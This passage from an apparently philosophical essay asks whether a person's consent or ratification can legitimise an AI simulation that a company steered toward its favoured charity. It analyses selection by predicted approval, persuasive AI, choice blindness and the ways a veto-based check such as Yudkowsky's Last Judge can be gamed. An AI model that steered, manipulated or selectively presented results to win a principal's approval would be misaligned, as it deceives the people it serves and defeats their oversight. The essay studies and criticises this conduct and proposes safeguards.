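| Complaint | Unused | Matching | Unauthorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| False attribution | No: there is no audience | Yes, if the company presents the result as an honest simulation's | Yes, and the bank had no permission to speak for her |
| Breach of trust | Yes, because the company steered in order to pay A | Yes | No, though the bank breaks other duties |
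| Exclusion | Only as an attempt | Only if defensible settings disagree | Yes, from the whole decision |
| Domination | Yes, until she leaves and the company deletes the model | Yes | Yes, and she can't leave |
| Use of her authority as a mere means | Only as an attempt | Yes | No: the bank invents the authority |

Domination is the only wrong that appears in every column, but the same complaint could be made against an honest operator without safeguards. Breach of trust best explains the wrong in the original steered version, because it depends on the reason for the steering and the task Ruth set, and neither changes with whether the company pays or whether A is the right answer. It can't explain the wrong in what the bank did, which is better described as false attribution and exclusion.

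The complaints also overlap, so a company guilty of all five hasn't necessarily behaved five times as badly as a company guilty of one. When Ruth's company keeps the run that ends in A, that single act betrays her trust, decides a question that was hers and uses her authority for the company's own purposes. Reporting the result as hers is a separate act and a further wrong. If the company told charity A that it had picked the run itself, it would no longer be misrepresenting Ruth, but it would still have misused the power she gave it.

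## Whether the person's endorsement makes the result legitimate

The company that steered Ruth's simulation to charity A could defend itself by claiming hypothetical consent, meaning that she *would* agree to the gift if she thought about it carefully. It could also say that when she signed up, she authorized the system to choose for her. In the ratified version, it could add that it showed her the result and she approved.

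Hypothetical consent depends on what a simulated or imagined Ruth would say. Prior authorization depends on what the real Ruth said before anyone knew the result, and ratification depends on what she says after seeing it.

### A contract that nobody made

The best-known objection to hypothetical consent comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who criticized John Rawls in the 1970s. Rawls had defended principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all. If someone would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned that it was valuable, that doesn't entitle you to buy it for $100 on Wednesday.

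Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, considers the same objection as it applies to consent in general. The objection is that consent is a power to change what others may do, and this power changes nothing unless someone uses it. Similarly, if you are thirsty and there is no water, it doesn't help that there would have been water in other circumstances.

Enoch also considers the objection that hypothetical consent is superfluous. Suppose an unconscious patient would agree to a blood transfusion because she wants to go on living. Her wish to live seems to justify the transfusion by itself. He sets out the argument in five steps:

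1. The transfusion is permissible because she would consent to it.
2. She would consent because of certain reasons, such as her wish to live.
3. If one thing holds because of another, and that holds because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. The transfusion is therefore permissible because of her reasons.
5. Her hypothetical consent therefore does no work in justifying it.

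Enoch is willing to grant the first four steps but not the last. He compares hypothetical consent to solubility. Whether a substance dissolves in water depends on its physical structure, but its solubility may still be the best explanation of some biological effect if any soluble substance would have had that effect. Similarly, the patient might agree out of fear of death, love for her family or a desire to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may go ahead whatever her reason, then her hypothetical consent explains why he may do so better than any particular reason does.

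This reply makes the company's task harder, because listing A's merits isn't enough to defend the gift. The company has to show that Ruth would agree to it, for whatever reasons move her.

### Non-alienation and sovereignty

Enoch answers Dworkin's objection by asking why we want the actual thing rather than a hypothetical one. Hypothetical water is useless because we want water to drink. Whether hypothetical consent is also useless depends on why actual consent matters, and Enoch thinks it matters for two reasons.

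One is *non-alienation*, which means people's lives should fit the commitments they see as central to who they are. Enoch compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if they were awake. The first is afraid of needles and would like to be rid of the fear. The second is a Christian Scientist whose faith forbids transfusions. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the first patient, but that treating the second is more troubling because it would be an assault on her self. Neither patient has refused, so the difference must lie in what they would say and how deeply they would mean it.

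The other reason is *sovereignty*, which means having the last word on a matter that is yours to decide. Enoch imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, won't pass him the salt. Salting his dinner isn't central to his identity, but the decision is his. If he insists, it doesn't matter that he would decide differently under better conditions. Hypothetical consent can serve non-alienation but not sovereignty, which requires respecting his actual decision.

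Ruth's gift is more like the salt case than the transfusion case. If A and B both fit her deepest values, neither gift alienates her, so non-alienation gives the company no reason to pick A over B. The choice between them is a matter of sovereignty, and since Ruth is awake and has a phone, the company could ask her. Enoch mentions the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. Ruth could reasonably feel the same way about her £10,000.

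Enoch points out that hypothetical consent could still make an act less wrong without making it permissible. If Ruth would have agreed to donate to A, secretly sending her money there is probably less bad than sending it to a charity she despises.

Enoch argues that a dictatorship that always governed in line with its subjects' deepest commitments would still be a dictatorship, because the subjects would have no say. The same objection would apply to an AI system that acted on a perfectly accurate extrapolation of humanity's wishes, if nobody had agreed to let it rule.

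### When the procedure supplies its own consent

Hypothetical consent can give only limited support, and only if the person really would consent. The company's evidence that Ruth would consent comes from the simulation, where the simulated Ruth approved of giving to A. But every run that ends in A contains a simulated Ruth who favours A, and the operator kept one of those runs. It could have produced the same "consent" for any donor with at least one defensible run ending in A.

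The company could ask the simulated Ruth whether she minds the reruns. If she does, it can rerun that question too, until a run ends with her accepting them.

Someone with no interest in the result could build a separate simulation of Ruth, fix its settings in advance and use it to test whether she would accept what the company did. The test would provide evidence about her. It still wouldn't be her decision, so it could help with non-alienation but not with sovereignty.

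A much simpler hypothetical, which requires no simulated reflection, is whether Ruth as she is now would agree to the gift if the company told her about the discarded runs. This adds one fact to what she knows, as in Enoch's example of a person about to step onto an unstable bridge. You share no language and have no time to explain, so you hold them back, because they would agree if they knew about the danger. Ruth asked for the result of careful reflection and would very likely reject one that the company had picked for its own reasons. This form of hypothetical consent takes the least guesswork, and it counts against the company. The company also has less excuse than you do at the bridge, because nothing prevented it from explaining, and even at the bridge you may hold the person back only until an interpreter arrives.

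### How far Ruth's instruction reaches

Ruth gave the company actual authority, so Dworkin's objection doesn't apply to her instruction. But she may not have authorized everything the company did with it. The law has rules about this for *agents*, who are people or companies that act for someone else, the *principal*. The company might not legally be Ruth's agent, and the rules vary between countries, but much of the reasoning behind them applies to her case.

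The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out rules that American courts often follow. An agent has *actual authority* for an act if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the agent to do it. UNIDROIT, an international body that drafts model rules for commercial contracts, adds that an agent may do whatever is necessary to achieve the purpose of the authority.

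An honest operator meets both standards. It has to put the arguments in some order, so permission to compute what Ruth would want includes permission to choose the order. But that permission doesn't let the company select the answer by discarding the runs that end in B, because the computation doesn't require it and the company can't reasonably believe that Ruth wants it.

The company may point to its broad terms of service. DeMott, in *Ratification*, explains that a principal can consent in general terms, without approving each of an agent's dealings. Consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal has to be more specific. Under the American Law Institute's rules, the agent has to obtain it in good faith, deal fairly and disclose every fact that it should know would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The consent must also concern a particular act, or a type of act that the principal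 could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. A clause permitting "any reasonable procedure" wouldn't meet these conditions. A clause such as "we may rerun your simulation until it picks one of our partner charities" might, if the company made sure that Ruth saw it.

Principals can also say they don't want to know certain facts. If Ruth told the company not to bother her with technical details, it needn't tell her which order of arguments it used. But she hasn't asked not to be told that the company has a favourite charity.

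European data protection law makes a similar distinction. Pistilli and Trevelin explain that a company relying on consent to use personal data for several purposes should get people's consent for each one. Working out what Ruth would want and raising money for A are separate purposes.

Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent's authority ends if the principal withdraws it or if circumstances change so that the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. A well-founded prediction that Ruth would say no can therefore end the company's authority. The company can't gain authority by predicting that she would say yes, because authority has to come from something she has said or done. If the company has good reason to think that Ruth would cancel once she understood how the system works, it should stop and ask her.

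### Approving without the facts

A principal can also approve an agent's unauthorized act afterwards. In law, this is called ratification, and it binds the principal as if the agent had had authority all along. DeMott, who served as Reporter for the third Restatement of Agency, explains that ratification requires consent that is more specific than many advance instructions. The principal must know all the material facts, and it must be clear which conduct they are approving.

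Courts have applied this rule to agents who hid an interest of their own. Course notes from the University of Lucknow describe a 1907 Indian case in which a man asked his agent to buy grain for him, and the agent secretly supplied his own at a higher price. The man approved the purchase without knowing whose grain it was, and the court held that his approval was invalid. In *Prentiss v. Nelson*, an 1897 American case, an agent kept $500 without the property owner's knowledge. The court said that even if the owner had approved the sale, the approval wouldn't have bound him, and that someone in his position could disavow the deal on learning the facts.

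In *Kristensen v Credit Payment Servs Inc* (2018), the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered an unwanted text message offering loans of up to $5,000. A marketing company had hired the firm that sent it. The court held that the marketing company hadn't ratified the message, because it didn't know the firm was breaking the law on such messages and knew nothing that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. The court's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, revised in March 2025, requires a conscious decision to approve, made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events".

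These cases suggest that Ruth's approval doesn't bind her if the company hid the discarded runs. The company is most like the agent in the Indian case, whose client got the grain he had asked for but didn't know the agent had an interest in the sale.

There are exceptions. According to the legal news site JD Supra, a principal can choose to ratify an act while aware of not having all the facts. Principals also take on the risk of not knowing the facts if they know enough that a reasonable person would have investigated. If the company told Ruth that other runs had ended differently and offered to show them to her, and she said not to bother, it would be fair to hold her to her approval. It might also be fair if she had seen A advertised as a "partner charity" on the company's website, but that seems harsh, because people don't usually expect a partnership to affect a simulation of their own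 reflection.

The requirement that approval be specific also matters. DeMott describes *Siener v. Zeff*, in which a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client recovered the same amount from a fund that protects clients from dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping this money. The court held that this wasn't clear without further investigation, since he had signed nothing stating that accepting the payment would approve the settlement. If Ruth says "A sounds good", she may be approving the charity, the payment or the claim that A is her considered choice, but she is hardly approving reruns she has never heard of.

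Suppose the company sends Ruth a statement every January, and for five years she files it without replying. DeMott explains that silence alone isn't consent, although courts can infer consent from past dealings, for instance if the other party has reason to take silence as agreement. South African law may be the most protective, because it requires that the principal's conduct have no reasonable interpretation other than consent. Ruth's silence has several others, including that she trusts the company or doesn't read its statements.

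### Is the steering a material fact?

The company could argue that Ruth knew everything that mattered. She knew which charity received the money, how much it received and what it does. The previous Restatement, from 1958, gives this argument some support. It treated facts as material if they substantially affected whether an obligation existed or how large it was, and distinguished them from facts that affected only the value of a deal or the inducement to make it. The company could say that the simulation was only an inducement.

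This argument is plausible if Ruth approved only the gift. Suppose she already knew A well, had visited its clinics and would have approved a gift to A no matter who suggested it. Learning about the reruns would make her angry with the company, but it probably wouldn't change her mind about A.

The argument fails if she approved A *as her own considered choice*. The company told her in effect that careful reflection would lead her to A, and she had no other way to check. The reruns determine whether she had any reason to believe this. They would also reasonably affect her judgment, which is the American Law Institute's standard for consent to disloyal conduct.

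Even if the company can't disclose all of a simulation's hundreds of technical details, it could tell Ruth, "We ran your simulation ten times. Two runs ended in A, and we kept one of those results because we prefer A." Ruth can see why this matters without understanding anything about the order of arguments.

Steering matters less if every defensible setting leads to A, because then what the company told Ruth about herself was well supported. The company's willingness to cheat would still be relevant if she were deciding whether to renew her subscription.

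### Whether the origin of an approval matters

The legal rule is about what Ruth knew. Philosophers of autonomy disagree about whether anything besides her present attitudes matters at all.

On *structural* theories, an attitude is someone's own if it fits together with the rest of her attitudes in the right way. Harry Frankfurt proposed the best-known version in 1971. People have *higher-order* desires about which desires to have and act on. The patient who fears needles wants to avoid the transfusion, but he also wants not to be ruled by that fear. The Christian Scientist's desire to refuse it is more fully her own than his is, because she also wants to be someone who refuses.

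One problem is that a higher-order desire may need endorsement too, and so on without end. As Enoch notes, Frankfurt later tried to stop this regress by adding something like a decisive commitment. Frankfurt also held that it doesn't matter how a person acquired the desires she identifies with.

On historical theories, how a person came to endorse her values matters. In Alfred Mele's example, a dean has an academic called Beth brainwashed into working harder. The brainwashing gives her the same values as her colleague Ann, who has always been devoted to her work. Both women now wholeheartedly endorse their long hours. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, but we can't distinguish them on a structural theory, because they differ only in their past.

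Everyone's values have causes that they didn't choose, so a historical theory needs to explain which causes undermine autonomy. John Christman's answer, first published in 1991, depends on the person's own view of how her desires formed. Roughly, he considers a desire autonomous if she didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to it, provided nothing interfered with her ability to reflect. One of Mele's conditions for autonomy is that the person's beliefs allow informed deliberation about the matters that concern her.

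Enoch, in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, proposes that a preference isn't autonomous if an injustice played an appropriate role in causing it. An injustice can help cause a preference without playing that kind of role. If a taxi driver cheats you by taking a longer route, and you meet your future husband when you get out, the injustice helped cause your love for him, but your love is still your own. If Ruth approves A because of the misleading result, the company's breach of trust plays a more direct part in her approval.

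The theories disagree most about the ratified version when Ruth relies on the company's word. The table also covers the cases in which she investigates A herself or learns about the reruns.

| How Ruth comes to approve A | Frankfurt | Christman | Mele | The legal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She believes the company's claim that she would choose A on reflection | Her own, if she endorses it wholeheartedly | Probably not her own, because she would reject it if she knew how it arose | Not fully autonomous, because she lacks information she needs | Not binding, if the reruns are material |
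| She spends a month investigating A and never learns about the reruns | Her own | Probably her own, unless she would disown it on learning why she first looked at A | Probably autonomous as a judgment about A | Arguably binding for the gift, but not for the steering |
| She learns about the reruns and still approves | Her own | Her own | Autonomous, other things being equal | Binding |

If Ruth says she is glad her money went to A, it seems presumptuous for a philosopher to tell her that her approval isn't really hers. This makes Frankfurt's view attractive, but accepting a historical theory doesn't require overruling her either. On Christman's account, the best way to find out whether the approval is hers is to tell her how it came about and see whether she still stands by it.

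The historical theories seem more convincing in the first row. Ruth identifies with her wish to follow careful reflection, and she approves A because she thinks it satisfies that wish. Her attitudes are fully consistent, but only because the company misled her about where reflection would take her.

The comparison with Beth calls for some caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term *global manipulation* for the radical reprogramming imagined in debates about free will, and notes that few philosophers have explored how it relates to everyday manipulation. Ruth has kept her values, and her approval is suspect because of one false belief that the company could correct with an email.

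### What approval permits and what it cancels

If Ruth's approval is valid, it can permit what happens next, such as A keeping the money or the company sending more. It might also cancel the wrong the company did when it steered the simulation.

The law sometimes treats these effects as one. In a case about forgeries connected with a loan, a jury awarded a woman $30,000 in damages, but the Supreme Court of California agreed with the defendant that her ratification of the forgeries relieved him of any liability to her for damages. Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine* describes a related rule, under which a principal's free and fully informed agreement in effect "cleanses" the agent's disloyalty.

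DeMott thinks treating ratification as all or nothing can be unfair to the principal, who may approve a deal only to avoid a worse loss. Suppose an agent lends out a client's money without permission and the borrower goes bankrupt. The client has to claim in the bankruptcy to get anything back, and under American law, doing so doesn't release the agent. English law lets principals ratify an act for one purpose and not another, and under French and Belgian law they can expressly keep their claims against the agent.

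Ruth may need the same option. If A has already spent her £10,000 on medicine, she may not want A to pay it back. She can let A keep the money and still demand an apology, a refund of the company's fee and an honest simulation next year.

The two effects also require different knowledge. Ruth has to know about the gift and understand that she may object before she can let A keep it, but to forgive the company for steering, she also has to know that it steered. In the ratified version, she doesn't know about the steering, so her approval can't cancel that wrong, even if it permits what A does with the money.

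The company had no permission when it kept the run that ended in A, and even Ruth's informed approval afterwards can't change that. She can forgive the company, drop her complaint or say that she doesn't mind. In minor matters this is often all anyone wants, as when a friend borrows your umbrella and tells you later.

Ruth's being pleased with the result doesn't make it legitimate. Enoch imagines a Christian Scientist whose religion forbids accepting a transfusion but doesn't treat having received one as bad. If doctors gave her one anyway, she might wake up happy to be alive, but they would still have had a reason not to treat her that they wouldn't have had with the patient who feared needles. Similarly, if A's annual report delights Ruth, that may show that A suits her, but it doesn't give the company the permission it lacked.

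### Asking Ruth gives manipulation a target

In the original steered version, the company never influenced Ruth, so it arguably didn't manipulate her. It loses this defence when it asks her to ratify the result. It now wants her to believe something and make a decision, and it shows her a result it selected for that purpose.

This case fits several accounts of manipulation. The company leads her to believe something about herself that it knows is poorly supported, which is trickery. She doesn't know how it chose the result and couldn't easily find out, so the influence is hidden. The company also doesn't care whether the result reveals her reasons to her, as long as she says yes.

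This form of influence may be harder to resist than the slanted arguments in the persuaded version. Ruth can look up A's results if the system exaggerates them. But if it tells her that she would choose A after a month of careful thought, she can check only by doing that thinking, which she is using the system to avoid. She may also attribute any doubts to not having reflected enough.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that medical ethicists widely believe that manipulation undermines the validity of consent, though they disagree about which influences are manipulative. If they are right, Ruth's approval doesn't show that the company acted legitimately, because the company got it by manipulating her.

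The company could avoid this by telling Ruth about all the runs and its preference for A. Her decision to approve or refuse would then be informed and carry real authority, but the steered result would add nothing to that authority.

An honest operator that asks for Ruth's approval can influence her answer by how it asks, even if nobody intends it to. It has to decide how to word the result, whether to mention the runner-up and what happens if she doesn't reply. A system that selected results by how likely she was to approve them could exploit this influence. Staying silent would avoid the risk but give Ruth no chance to object, so the risk is a reason to present the result carefully rather than withhold it.

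### When the person says no

Suppose the company shows Ruth the result and explains how it got there, and she refuses. Yudkowsky holds that between humans, an informed refusal "settles it". He adds that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He says society recognizes an exception for parents and children, but he calls such exceptions dangerous.

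Yudkowsky's rule covers informed refusals, but some refusals are less clear. In one example, Fred won't consider that the diamond might be in box B and won't discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but he would be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky treats Fred's volition here as muddled, which makes it harder to know how to help him but doesn't give anyone a clear mandate to act against what he says.

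Yudkowsky uses a story about a genie to show why a superintelligent system needs different precautions. The genie tries to warn Fred that his wish is dangerous, but Fred indignantly orders it to stop arguing and obey. It grants the wish, which kills him. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between this and shooting Fred. A sufficiently powerful helper therefore can't excuse itself by saying it explained the danger and then followed orders.

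The genie example supports refusing to carry out a dangerous wish, but not doing something to Fred that he has refused. Yudkowsky's larger proposal goes further because it measures agreement among people's *extrapolated* volitions, so one person's actual protest wouldn't necessarily stop the system.

This exception doesn't cover Ruth's company, because both of Yudkowsky's reasons for the human rule, unreliable guesses and the urge to interfere, apply to a company with a favourite charity. A better model of Ruth might make the company's guesses more reliable, but it wouldn't change the company's preference for A.

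Ruth also needs less information to refuse than to approve. Her approval can give the company permission it doesn't yet have only if the company doesn't hide what she is approving. If she refuses, her money stays where it is, and she needs no special knowledge to keep it. She could turn down A because she dislikes its logo, knowing nothing about the reruns, and the company would still have to stop.

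## What a real person's approval can and cannot detect

Ruth can stop a payment by refusing it, but an extrapolator that can predict her answer never has to show her a result she would refuse. It can work out which results she would accept and offer her the one that best serves its own goals. This *selection by predicted approval* lets the company steer the result even if it asks Ruth every time and always accepts a refusal.

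### What a veto leaves open

Suppose the company has tried many settings and got 20 candidate results, each naming a different charity. Ruth would approve 8 of them and refuse the other 12. If the company can tell which 8 she would approve, it shows her its favourite among them, and she says yes. She never sees the other 7 she would have approved.

A choice among 20 equally likely options takes log₂(20), or about 4.3 bits. Ruth's veto narrows the 20 charities to 8, which supplies log₂(20/8), or about 1.3 bits. The company supplies the remaining 3 bits by picking one of the 8. By this measure, the company makes more than two-thirds of the decision, although Ruth has the final say. Its 3 bits are nearly twice the 1.6 bits that Yudkowsky would allow programmers who get three tries at defining CEV.

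| Charities Ruth would approve, out of 20 | Bits her veto accounts for | Bits left to the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 16 | 0.3 | 4 |

Her veto is powerful only if she would refuse many of the options. If all 20 charities are respectable, she may have little reason to refuse most of them.

Bits measure how far each side narrows the options, but not how well each side does. Suppose Ruth would approve any of her 8 favourite charities, and the company's ranking is unrelated to hers. On average, the charity she approves will be between fourth and fifth on her list of 20, and between second and third on the company's. Her approval rules out the 12 charities she likes least, but does little to get her favourite chosen.

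A company that couldn't predict Ruth's answers could reach the same result by offering its favourite charity, then its second favourite, and so on until she said yes. It would need 2.3 offers on average (21/9). But Ruth would see the offers she refused, which a company that could predict her answers wouldn't make. She might start to wonder how careful reflection could lead to so many different charities.

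Today's digital twins are poor at telling people apart, so a company that relied on one would often guess wrong about Ruth. But the company may not need a good model of her. If it knows that nearly all donors approve of well-known medical charities, it can offer her one of those.

Even a company that doesn't favour any particular result could disappoint her by showing her the one she is most likely to approve, because that result will tend to be close to her present opinions. She asked for the result of careful reflection, though, and one that surprises her at first may be more useful to her.

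### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky's Last Judge would have a similar veto on behalf of humanity. The programmers would choose someone tolerant and broad-minded, show them the outcome the AI is heading for, and accept only a yes or no in reply.

A yes from the judge restricts the AI more when the judge would approve fewer of the possible outcomes. It narrows the possibilities by about 10 bits if the judge would approve only one outcome in a thousand, but by just one bit if the judge would approve half. The tolerance Yudkowsky wants therefore makes the judge a weaker check on any system that can choose which outcome to present.

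He has a good reason to want a tolerant judge. He asks, "But should the past have a veto over the future?" and imagines Americans in 1800 looking at America in 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but he thinks most of them would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. He thinks something about the far future is guaranteed to horrify people today, *because* things will get better.

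A judge might also face a question with no obvious answer. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the judge sees grieving parents whose infants have developed into something other than human beings, reads wise philosophical justifications for this, and has to decide whether to shut down the AI. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this to happen, but he says if he wrote down ten such questions, he wouldn't get all ten right.

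He doesn't settle whether there should be a Last Judge. His general rule is to trust nothing until you have seen that it works better than you do, and he leaves the question of what kind of check this requires to later theory.

Ruth has the same difficulty with her own future views. She may now reject a conclusion that she would accept after a year of thought. Her refusal should still stop the payment, but it doesn't show that the idealization was wrong.

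Selection by predicted approval is less of a threat to Yudkowsky's design than to Ruth, because his extrapolation isn't supposed to aim at pleasing the judge. Arbital describes a way to protect a check from this influence. The project's contributors, as extrapolated, approve or reject the CEV of everyone on Earth. If any of the extrapolated people worry about this check, the system extrapolates them without that worry, so the prospect of a vote can't shape what the contributors vote on. The system also removes any thought the contributors have that the fallback plan might suit them better, so they judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow.

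Ruth's company could adopt a similar rule and settle on a result before anyone predicts whether she will approve it. The rule would be hard to enforce, because a simulation of Ruth can also be used to predict her approval. The company would have to refrain from using it that way, and an auditor would have to be able to confirm that the company had refrained.

### Defending choices that someone else made

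The calculation assumed that Ruth knows which charities she approves of. *Choice blindness* is people's failure to notice that an outcome isn't the one they chose. Experiments on it suggest that Ruth might also accept a result because someone tells her it is hers.

In the first of these experiments, in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that in 3 of the 15 trials, the experimenters used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. Participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time and had still not noticed 70% after the experiment. Some participants justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

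Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a similar trick on moral opinions. They approached people in a park, and 160 agreed to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated issues in the news, such as whether the law should forbid large-scale government surveillance of email. When participants turned the page, a slip of paper with some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions underneath. Someone who had strongly agreed with forbidding surveillance now appeared to have strongly agreed with permitting it. The researchers then asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, two of which the trick had reversed.

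Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Of the 160 people, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with more extreme ratings noticed more often, but those at the ends of the scale still missed 31% of the reversals. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing.

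These results suggest that Ruth could approve A and give sensible reasons for it even if an honest procedure would never have led to A, so her ability to explain her approval is weak evidence that the company was honest. She also has less to check against than the people in the park, who could compare the page with an answer they had given minutes earlier.

In other ways she is better placed than the participants, who had little to lose and answered on the spot. She has £10,000 at stake and can take a week to reply. The researchers also attributed to people a view they had supposedly just expressed, not one they *would* hold after reflection. We can't tell from these experiments whether people would be more suspicious of a claim about their future opinions or would defer to it because they assume the machine knows more.

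Hall and colleagues also suggest, more charitably, that accepting a reversal can show flexibility on hard questions rather than a lack of real opinions. If so, Ruth's approval could be sincere, but it wouldn't show that she would have reached A by herself.

The effects may vary between places. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) reports a version of the experiment that used political statements in Argentina, in person and online. Unlike earlier research in Sweden, it found no change in how people intended to vote. Participants were also less confident in the manipulated answers than in their real ones, even when they hadn't noticed the manipulation. The company could therefore ask Ruth how sure she is and treat a hesitant yes as a reason to look again. But a difference in average confidence may be too small to identify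 the false result in any one case.

The company can't avoid the problem by testing approval on a simulated Ruth. In a pilot for *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers asked a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to choose between two AI responses and then told it that it had chosen the other one. It caught 99 of 100 false claims. The researchers expected this because the model could look up its earlier answer in the conversation. It accepted the remaining one, where its preference had been weak, and contradicted its own reasoning. A simulated Ruth might therefore catch swaps that the real Ruth would miss, and we would learn little from its objections about how closely she checks.

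None of these experiments compared approval of honest results with approval of random ones, which would test ratification directly. Researchers could show some donors an honest idealization and others a charity picked at random from the same list of candidates, after everyone had agreed to the use of some false results. If 80% approved the honest result and 75% approved the random one, a donor's approval would be almost no evidence of honesty. If the figures were 80% and 20%, approval would be four times as likely after an honest result.

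### Predicting approval and then asking

The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind, uses predicted approval to help groups find common ground. Group members first write their opinions on a social or political question. The system drafts several group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and presents the one with the best predicted ranking overall. The members critique that statement, and the system revises it.

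*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the system with 5,734 participants, who preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them more informative, clearer and less biased. This suggests that a system can predict approval well enough to be useful without having a favourite of its own. The participants had more protection than Ruth, since they wrote their own opinions, criticized the drafts and said for themselves whether they agreed.

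The experiment doesn't show whether participants would have noticed a biased mediator. Several statements may be acceptable to everyone in a group, and an operator could choose the one that best suits its own politics. Participants' preference for that statement over a human mediator's wouldn't reveal the operator's bias, because they would be comparing it only with the human's statement, not with the others the machine could have offered.

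Tessler and colleagues also found that groups were less divided after the AI mediation, but not after members had simply shared their opinions with one another. This may be a benefit of deliberation, but it also means that agreement at the end partly reflects the process, so it can't serve as an independent check on that process. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that there has been relatively little research on how well language models work for such tasks, despite much speculation about using them.

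### When people can correct the system but don't

Habermolt, a public website, goes further by letting AI agents take part in discussions for people who are absent. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It then joins discussions on its own initiative, writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks possible group statements. Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has written, which makes Habermolt the real system closest to the ratified version of Ruth's case.

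*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studied a site where AI agents submit opinions to discussions on behalf of their users. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 had ever revised one. There is reason to doubt that the agents represented the other 83 accurately. Within each discussion, opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike than opinions that followed an interview on the topic (similarity scores of 0.745 and 0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes about their users didn't write more distinctive opinions.

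The comparison is limited because it included only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and people who agree to an interview may have more unusual views. Nobody asked the other 83 users whether their agents had represented their views accurately. Still, the low rate of revision is one more reason not to treat silence as approval.

The site sends users a weekly email to encourage them to review their agent's actions. A language model scores each unreviewed action for the risk that it misrepresents the user, and the email highlights the riskiest one. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but the model checks each action against the agent's own notes, so an opinion that follows wrong notes will look safe. If Ruth's company controlled the scoring, it could steer her attention away from the results she is most likely to question.

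### When the system argues for its own result

So far, the company has shown Ruth the result and waited for her answer. It could also have the system talk her into saying yes.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The AI systems shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers, and 4.6 more than elite debaters, who included four world champions. Many of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, but the AI still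 shifted opinions by 4.1 points more.

The fourth experiment is closer to Ruth's case because it involved giving to charity. Each participant received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7p compared with a chat about a neutral topic. The AI increased it by about 21p.

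People were also bad at noticing a persuader's inaccurate claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated with whether participants felt the other side had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

A system with these abilities could make Ruth willing to approve more results. In the policy experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans. Suppose Ruth would otherwise refuse 12 charities, but a conversation made her willing to accept 4 of them. The company could then choose among 12 charities instead of 8, and her veto would account for only 0.7 bits.

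Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test ratification. Nobody told the participants that a position was what they would believe after careful reflection, and in the charity experiment they decided how much to give to one cause, not which of several to support. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than giving away £10,000. So we don't know whether attributing a conclusion to Ruth would make the system's arguments more persuasive or make her wary.

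### Better ways to ask

**Showing several results** would give Ruth more than a veto. Suppose the company shows her three of the 8 charities she would approve, chosen without regard to her ranking, and she picks the one she likes best. On average, her pick will be a little below second on her list, instead of between fourth and fifth. But a company that can predict her choice can put A next to two charities she dislikes, which leaves her no better off than with a veto. A fixed rule should therefore decide what she sees, such as showing the three results that came up most often across all the runs. Comparing three charities would still take her time, and she hired the company partly to avoid that work. If it showed her all 20, she would be doing the whole job herself.

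If the company disclosed the settings it tried, Ruth could see how often the runs disagreed. The company should also say whether it predicted her approval and used the prediction to choose what to show her, since a company that predicts well may have no discarded runs to disclose. People are bad at detecting inaccurate claims, so she would need an auditor to check these disclosures. An audit costs money and gives another organization access to her data.

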